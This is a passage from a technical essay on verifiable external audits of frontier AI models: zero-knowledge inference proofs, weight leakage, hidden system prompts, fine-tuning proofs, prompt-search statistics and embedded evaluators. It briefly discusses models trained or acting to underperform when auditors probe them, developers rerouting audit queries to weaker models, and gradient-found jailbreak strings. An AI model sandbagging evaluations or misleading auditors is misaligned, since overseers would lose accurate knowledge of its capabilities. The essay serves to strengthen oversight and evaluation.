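Sampling also works inside a single reply. Song's prover checks randomly chosen pieces of the computation, plus a sample of the generated tokens. It needs 315 samples, many more than 60, because no auditor picks them. Instead, the prover derives its sample from a hash of its own data, so a dishonest developer could keep making small changes until the sample missed the false parts. The 315 samples are enough to account for 2⁶⁴ such attempts. When an outsider supplies the random seed, 153 are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

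Song designed these checks to catch providers that save money by substituting a cheaper model. In tests on a small model, practically all of the computation failed the checks after such a substitution. The default settings let a provider replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. That may be acceptable to a customer who wants to know which model is answering, but changing one digit in a command can make an attack fail. Lowering the limit from half to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work, and even then a single changed digit would usually go undetected.

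Wang suggests a different way to reduce the work, by checking only the layers where errors would affect the output most. In three small language models, the most sensitive half of the layers accounted for 62–86% of the total sensitivity to errors. Wang treats this as a way to make better use of a limited audit budget and accepts that a full guarantee requires checking every layer.

### How long the weights stay secret

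Each Sable proof reveals a little of the model. Before committing, the prover encodes every column of weights into twice as many numbers, so that any half of them are enough to reconstruct the column. Each proof reveals some of these numbers at 153 random places. After about 19,000 proofs, an auditor would have half of them and could recover every weight with ordinary algebra. The audit above, cut into pieces of 4,096 tokens, needs 24,414 proofs, so if a developer used Sable for it, the auditor could recover the whole model before the audit finished.

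FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment covers only a limited number of batches. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, which Pogorelec reports is enough for about 16 million requests. If an auditor's questions are proved one at a time, each uses a whole batch, so the auditor should be held to the batch limit rather than the request figure. At 1,024 tokens per request, the audit would take about 98,000 batches, or 14% of the limit. Making a new commitment takes only 39 minutes, but the auditor would then want evidence that it contains the same weights as the old one. Song's commitment has no such limit.

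Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof doesn't protect the content of the answers. A competitor could train a model on them (distillation), and Constantin notes that AI companies have accused rivals of doing this on a large scale in 2026. An auditor who asks for a hundred million tokens of the model's best work on hard problems receives excellent training data, some of which may also be working attacks. A developer will therefore want to limit the number of questions and choose who may ask them.

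A missing proof can reveal information about the network. An honest developer that serves the floating-point original can't prove an answer that differs from the integer version's. Whether the answers differ depends on numbers inside the network, and Song shows that someone who sends enough questions can learn about those numbers from which proofs fail.

Some inputs push a number inside Sable's version of the model out of its permitted range, and the prover can't produce a proof. Anyone can confirm this by rerunning the model if its weights are open, but if they are secret, the auditor can't tell whether the proof really failed or the developer was avoiding the question. The auditor and the developer should agree in advance how many questions may go unproved, and the auditor should report those separately instead of counting them as the model's failures.

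### Who sees the auditor's questions

The developer runs the model and so sees every prompt the auditor sends. NanoZK can hide the auditor's input from other people who check the proof, but Wang says it can't hide the input from the developer. After a private test, the developer could train its next model on the questions. It could also study how the auditor elicits dangerous abilities and train the model to perform badly when those methods are used.

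Some providers promise not to keep customers' data. Kang argues in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (2026) that auditors with private benchmarks have no evidence that the software keeps this promise. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported signs of privacy failures at several providers, including for requests that were supposed to leave no record. OpenRouter, which passes requests to other companies' models, then withdrew 125 connections from its no-retention option.

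Encrypted computation could in principle hide the prompts from the developer as well. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses methods designed for privacy to verify the answers too, with less computation than zero-knowledge proofs. Until something like this works for the largest models, a careful auditor should assume that each private question can be used only once.

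### Refusals and hidden instructions

Proved query access to the wrong version of a model is of little use. If the auditor asks the public version to break into a server and it refuses, the developer can give a valid proof of the refusal, but the auditor still doesn't know whether the model could have done it. The auditor needs access to the helpful-only model, which is trained not to refuse, and some assurance that it is as capable as the public one, since a developer could commit to a weak model and call it the helpful-only version.

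Other refusals come from outside the model. Companies often run a separate program that blocks dangerous requests or answers, and a proof about the model's weights doesn't cover that program. Song leaves such filters out of the first version of FlashProve-Next. The developer should switch them off for an audit.

A hidden instruction could do more harm, because the auditor might never notice it. Many services add their own text before the user's prompt, and a provider could easily use that text to tell the model to avoid anything related to hacking. In Sable, the person checking the proof must receive the entire input, and a proof about an input with a secret beginning fails the check. FlashProve-Next allows secret instructions as long as the provider has committed to them. That protects a company's trade secrets, but an auditor measuring dangerous capability should insist on writing or reading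 every word the model receives.

### Proofs of fine-tuning

An auditor who wants to test fine-tuning must leave the training to the developer, since only the developer has the weights. The developer can already prove that an answer came from the fine-tuned weights. But to prove that those weights came from training the original model on the auditor's examples, it would have to prove every training step. Each step runs the model forwards, works backwards through it to calculate how each weight affected the error, and then adjusts the weights.

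Researchers have done this only for small networks. Liang and colleagues collected published figures for each system's computing requirements, except for the first system, which they ran on their own hardware.

| System | What it trained | Parameters | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | A simple statistical classifier | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour for the commitment |
| Confidential-DPproof | A simple classifier for image features | 41,000 | 100 hours |
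| ZKAudit | An image-recognition network | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per training step |
| Kaizen | An image-recognition network | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per training step |

At Kaizen's speed, 300 training steps would take about three days to prove. A language model with 32 billion parameters is more than 3,000 times as large as Kaizen's network. If proving time grew in proportion, one step would take a month and 300 steps more than 26 years. Researchers have built proofs for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An attacker on a small budget might well use LoRA, so these proofs could cover a realistic part of the elicitation class long before anyone can prove full fine-tuning.

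zkLLMPoT takes a shortcut. Despite its name, which stands for a proof of training, it proves nothing about how the training went. It can show that one committed model does better than another on texts the auditor chose after both commitments. Liang and colleagues cite published experiments in which further training on biomedical texts lowered a model's average error on new ones from 1.32 to 0.99, a difference their method could easily detect. An auditor could hold back some of its worked attacks and require the developer to prove a similar improvement on them. This would expose a developer that had skipped the training altogether, but not one that had trained the model a little and stopped early.

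Whether the auditor needs a proof of training depends on the result. If the fine-tuned model solves 60 tasks, the auditor can be fairly confident that the original model is dangerous in the hands of someone who can fine-tune it, since the developer had no reason to inflate a score that counts against it. If it solves only 33, the auditor will want to know whether the developer followed the recipe, and no existing proof can show this for full fine-tuning of a large language model.

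## How much of the gap proved queries can close

Suppose the auditor gets proved query access to the helpful-only model and spends a month on it. With the auditor's best prompt and scaffold, the model solves 44 of the 100 cyber tasks, compared with 31 under the developer's fixed elicitation. Elicited capability is therefore at least about 44, but the auditor can't tell whether somebody else could get the model past the threshold of 50.

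With proved queries, the developer can no longer choose weak prompts or pass a hard question to a weaker model. The limit is now the auditor's own skill and budget. If A is the set of methods the auditor has tried, including the developer's e₀, then

S(M, e₀) ≤ max { S(M, e) : e ∈ A } ≤ C(M)

The middle term is the auditor's new lower bound, and the auditor can raise it by adding methods to A.

How far queries can raise a proved score depends on why the first score was low. Glazunov and Brand raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 100% using only prompts, tools and repeated attempts, so an auditor limited to queries could have done the same. But in *The Elicitation Game*, only fine-tuning recovered some models' programming ability, so queries alone would have closed little of the gap for them.

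### Searching without hints

Suppose a small share p of the prompts an auditor might write would get the model to solve a task it still fails. If failed prompts give no hint about where to look next and the auditor tries n prompts at random, at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one prompt in a million works, an auditor who tries 10,000 different prompts has about a 1% chance of finding one that does. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about three million.

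A long run of failures does put a limit on p. Suppose the auditor tries 3,000 random prompts and they all fail. If one prompt in 1,000 worked, this would happen only 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that p, the share of prompts that work, is below about 0.1%. But an attacker who tries 100,000 prompts could still expect up to 100 successes, and may need only one.

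To rule that attacker out, the auditor has to make many more tries than the attacker does. For 100,000 random tries to have at most a 5% chance of success, p must be below about one in two million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 5.8 million failures in a row, or 58 times as many tries as the attacker makes. This ratio is about the same for any large number of attacker tries. At 6.4 cents per Sable proof, proving all those answers would cost about $370,000, though an auditor could save most of that by checking a random sample.

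All of this assumes that the attacker draws prompts from the same source as the auditor. Thousands of failed English prompts put no statistical limit on what the model can do when prompted in another language or run in a scaffold published later. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that repeated sampling, longer reasoning and scaffolds add more and more capability after training. If so, the set of methods the auditor sampled from keeps growing after the audit.

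### When failures carry information

Good testers don't write prompts at random. They read the failed attempts and change whatever went wrong, which can make the search enormously faster.

Suppose an attack has three steps, and for each step only one instruction in 100 gets the model through. A prompt with three random instructions works once in a million tries. But an auditor in a proved agent session can see how far the model got, so they can work on the first step until it succeeds, keep that instruction, and move on to the next. This takes about 100 tries per step on average, or 300 in total.

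The saving depends on whether the steps can be solved separately. If the best instruction for the first step leaves the model unable to complete the second, the auditor has to go back to the first. Feedback is useless when all failures look alike, as with a model that answers only yes or no. If the model is deliberately imitating a weaker one, its failures could mislead the auditor.

For some problems, feedback turns an infeasible search into an easy one. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) describes a classic example, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. A black box takes 100 bits and returns one. The task is to find a rule of the form "add up these particular bits and see whether the total is odd" that agrees with the box on at least 75% of inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ rules of this form, or about 10³⁰.

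The algorithm splits the rules into two groups and uses a modest number of queries to estimate whether each group contains anything promising. It discards the groups that don't and splits each remaining group in two. At most 16 groups remain after any round, so 100 rounds need at most about 3,200 estimates.

The algorithm works because every query gives some information about all 2¹⁰⁰ rules at once. Nobody knows how to ask a language model a question that reveals whether any of a billion other prompts would work. Testers instead rely on partial progress and experience, which often help but guarantee nothing. In theory, models can have behaviours that no feasible amount of querying would find.

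### Forecasting from the best prompts

So far we have treated each prompt as either working or failing, but the same prompt can fail 999 times and succeed on the next attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this to learn from prompts that seem to have failed. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a given behaviour, in a small set of prompts. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

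The forecast depends on the best few prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests, and the experiments roughly confirm, that for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n⁻ᵏ

where c and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in the small set.

Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 prompts. One in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the best reaches 10⁻⁴. Going from the best of 100 prompts to the best of 1,000 therefore shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent reaches about −2.7 for the best of 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for the best of 100,000. The best of 100,000 prompts would then succeed about once in 60 attempts, even though the auditor would probably have seen no successes after trying each of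 its 1,000 prompts once.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests rather than only the best ones.

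Most of these tests used the probability of one specific answer, which a model can compute in a single pass over the text. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each request and counted how many contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

An auditor could combine this method with cryptographic proofs. The zkLLMPoT protocol already proves a model's loss on text that the auditor supplies, and the auditor can convert that loss into the probability that the model would write the text. An auditor who has a working attack could therefore ask for a proof of the model's probability of writing it. But that probability would understate the model's ability, because many other attacks might also work.

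The forecasts also cover less than elicited capability. They assume that future users will draw their prompts from the same source as the testers and won't adapt them to the model's answers, and the experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. Most of the models were trained to refuse such requests, so the results at least partly measure how often refusals fail. We don't yet know whether the success rates of prompts for a long cyber attack follow the same curve.

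Jones and colleagues point out that searching for the best prompt and forecasting from ordinary ones fail in different ways. A search can miss a prompt because it looks in the wrong place, or find one so strange that no real user would type it. It makes sense to use both methods, then treat a forecast well above the best score found so far as a reason to keep searching.

### Could an interactive proof show that nothing better exists?

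The auditor would like to replace the search with a proof that no method does much better than the best one found so far. Such proofs exist for some machine learning problems.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, consider a company that has trained a simple yes-or-no classifier for a client. The client can easily estimate the classifier's error rate, L(h), by trying it on fresh examples. But an error rate of 15% might be superb or terrible, depending on what the best classifier of the same kind, from a class H, could achieve. The company has to convince the client that

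L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

where L(H) is the lowest error rate in the class and ε is a small margin. The corresponding claim for the auditor is S(M, e) ≥ C(M) − ε. In both cases the score is easy to check, and the difficulty lies in what the rest of the class could do.

The simplest example is a rule with a single cut-off. Suppose a company flags a server as vulnerable if its software is more than three years old, and this is wrong for 20% of servers. To show that no other cut-off would do much better, the company makes two claims:

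- 10% of servers have software less than two years old and are vulnerable.
- 10% have software more than five years old and are safe.

A cut-off low enough to flag any of the young, vulnerable servers also flags all of the old, safe ones. So every cut-off gets at least one of these groups entirely wrong and has an error rate of at least 10%. The client can check both claims on about 900 random servers, which gives each share to within two percentage points. The client then knows, without trying any other cut-off, that the company's rule makes at most about twice as many errors as the best possible one.

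Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules with d separate cut-offs. Finding a good rule takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d, while checking one to within a factor of two takes roughly the square root of d. With 10,000 cut-offs, checking takes about 100 examples and finding takes about 10,000, ignoring constants and smaller factors. But they also construct a class of rules for which checking that a rule is nearly the best takes about as many examples as learning it.

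The cut-off proof works because the rules are ordered, so getting one group of servers right means making a mistake on another. Prompts and scaffolds have no known structure like this. One prompt's failure doesn't limit how well the next can do, even if the two differ by a single sentence, as the Naptime experiments showed.

Sometimes the task itself limits how well a model can score. If a server has a random ten-digit password and locks after ten guesses, no prompt can raise a model's chance of guessing it above one in a billion. This limit applies to every model, so it doesn't help tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

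Gur and colleagues prove a more general result that needs no special structure. For any finite class of rules, a client can check that a rule is nearly the best using very few examples, if the company has unlimited computing power. The company tries every rule and proves that it did so correctly. The client's work grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. With 10⁵⁰⁰ rules, the number of possible hundred-token prompts, the client's work would still be manageable, but the company would never finish trying them all.

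The same idea does work for a short list. Suppose the auditor writes 200 prompts and chooses five scaffolds, and the developer runs all 1,000 combinations on the 100 tasks. The developer could then prove that no combination scored above 44 in its run. This is an upper bound on the scores from that list, but attackers can use prompts and scaffolds that aren't on it.

Research on these proofs still mostly uses simple classifiers. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) connects the proofs to the problem of checking whether a source of random data matches a given description. *Refereed Learning* (2025) observes that most earlier work verifies that someone ran a particular learning or testing algorithm correctly, which is a different task from judging an opaque model without knowing how its developer trained it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that ordinary proofs of computation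 guarantee that a company ran the agreed program but not that the result is any good, and a proved score has the same limitation.

### What deeper access adds

Even if no proof can rule out a better method, an auditor can ask for more powerful ways to search for one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists what each level of access allows. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. White-box access adds the weights and everything the network computes, including gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the weights would affect the output. The table uses the paper's distinctions and adds what a cryptographic proof could contribute.

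| Access | What it adds to the search | Where a proof helps |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Hand-written prompts, automated trial and error, prompts that worked on other models | It shows that the committed model gave each answer |
| Token probabilities | Near misses that guide the search, and forecasts | It can show that the probabilities come from the committed model |
| Gradients and internal activity | A more direct search for prompts, and signs of an ability the model doesn't display | A proved query can confirm any prompt that the search finds |
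| Fine-tuning | Abilities that prompts fail to bring out | It shows that the answers come from the fine-tuned weights, but not yet how the developer trained them |
| A place inside the company | Unreported runs, earlier versions of the model, the engineers' best scaffolds | Outsiders can check the evaluator's published scores |

Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Queries can show that a failure exists. Understanding a network's internal workings could also provide evidence that there isn't one, but they concede that researchers can't yet do this thoroughly for large models.

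Gradients help less with language models than with image models because text changes in whole tokens rather than by tiny amounts, so some black-box methods are competitive. But gradient searches also find strings of apparent nonsense that a person or a trial-and-error program would be very unlikely to write. An auditor with only queries can still get some of this benefit by running a gradient search on an open model and trying the results on the closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way.

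If the developer supplies the gradients, it could send false ones. False gradients might waste the auditor's time, but they couldn't fake a success, because the auditor would confirm every promising prompt with an ordinary proved query. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, since wrong gradients may be the reason it failed.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum every auditor should get because it protects trade secrets, costs little, and works the same way for any kind of model. They also argue that evidence from queries can be unmistakably attributed to the system, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. When a company keeps its model secret and runs it on its own computers, this is true only if the company runs the right model, and proved queries show that it did. Cen and Alur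 agree that black-box access isn't always enough.

One proposal is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the law decides what to presume and who has to disprove it. The 3,000 failed prompts are enough to reject the presumption that at least one random prompt in 1,000 works. But if the law presumes that some affordable method gets the model to a score of 50, failed queries alone can't overturn that presumption, because it includes methods the auditor hasn't sampled.

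Developers worry that deeper access could leak their weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own programs on the model through a restricted interface, or having auditors work in a secure room at the company. Auditors have secrets too, such as unpublished test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside testing has to protect the privacy of both sides.

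### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the kind of access employees have. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, makes the case for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of the finished model come too late for risks that arise while a company is training the model or using it internally. Those risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which queries to the model can't reveal.

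An embedded evaluator could narrow the elicitation gap in ways that no outsider can, by asking the engineers for their best scaffold, trying it on the helpful-only model and looking for runs the company hasn't reported. If someone at the invented developer had once got a score of 55, an embedded evaluator might find the record in an afternoon, while an outsider with proved queries could search for months without reaching that score.

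The arrangements so far are more limited. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them, under which six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months with defined rules of access, and Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, so the pilot won't necessarily show how high a cyber score could go. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had pledged.

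Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure promised access produces useful results. The warning in its title also applies to proved queries, because an auditor with perfect access to the right model may spend only two days on it with a poor scaffold. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings don't influence the company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. "Nobody here has got this model above 40" would be a good claim to start with, because company records could refute it.

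Proofs could also help outsiders, who currently have to take embedded evaluators' word for what they saw. If an evaluator finds a set-up that scores 55, the company could publish a proof of that score without revealing the weights. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends detailed public reports at least every three months, which could include proved scores. Outsiders would still have to rely on the evaluator's honesty and judgment for any claim that nobody has found a higher score.

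### An experiment to measure the difference

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the elicitation gap an auditor can close with queries alone. Researchers could measure this now without cryptography, because a proof doesn't change the model's answers or make the auditor better at writing prompts. They would need models whose weights they can use freely and several teams of testers with equal budgets.

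One group of teams would get only queries. A second would also get token probabilities, a third could fine-tune the model, and a fourth would have the weights, the developer's scaffolds and the help of its engineers. Each team would develop its methods on one set of tasks, and the researchers would score them on another. The share of the gap that queries close is then

(best score with queries − fixed score) / (best score with full access − fixed score)

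If the fixed elicitation scores 31, the query teams reach 44 and the full-access teams reach 58, queries close 13 of the 27 points, or 48% of the gap. This figure is probably too high, because even the full-access teams may have missed something. If the model could actually score 70, queries would have closed only a third of the gap. The researchers should therefore include some password-locked models, whose full performance they can check.

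The experiment would need more than one team per group, since one good idea can change a score greatly. If teams in the same group typically differ by about eight points, researchers could estimate the average difference between two groups to within about nine points with eight teams per group. They should also vary the budget. If the query teams catch up with ten times the money, a regulator could choose between paying for a longer audit and demanding deeper access. If their scores level off far below the others', more queries won't help much, and the regulator should ask for fine-tuning.

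A separate test could measure what the proofs contribute. Some developers in the experiment would be allowed to cheat by rerouting questions to a weaker model or cutting replies short, and auditors would try to identify which ones did. Proofs add little to ordinary queries if auditors can usually detect the cheating by comparing answers. If auditors usually miss it, an audit without proofs could record a low score that doesn't reflect the committed model's performance.
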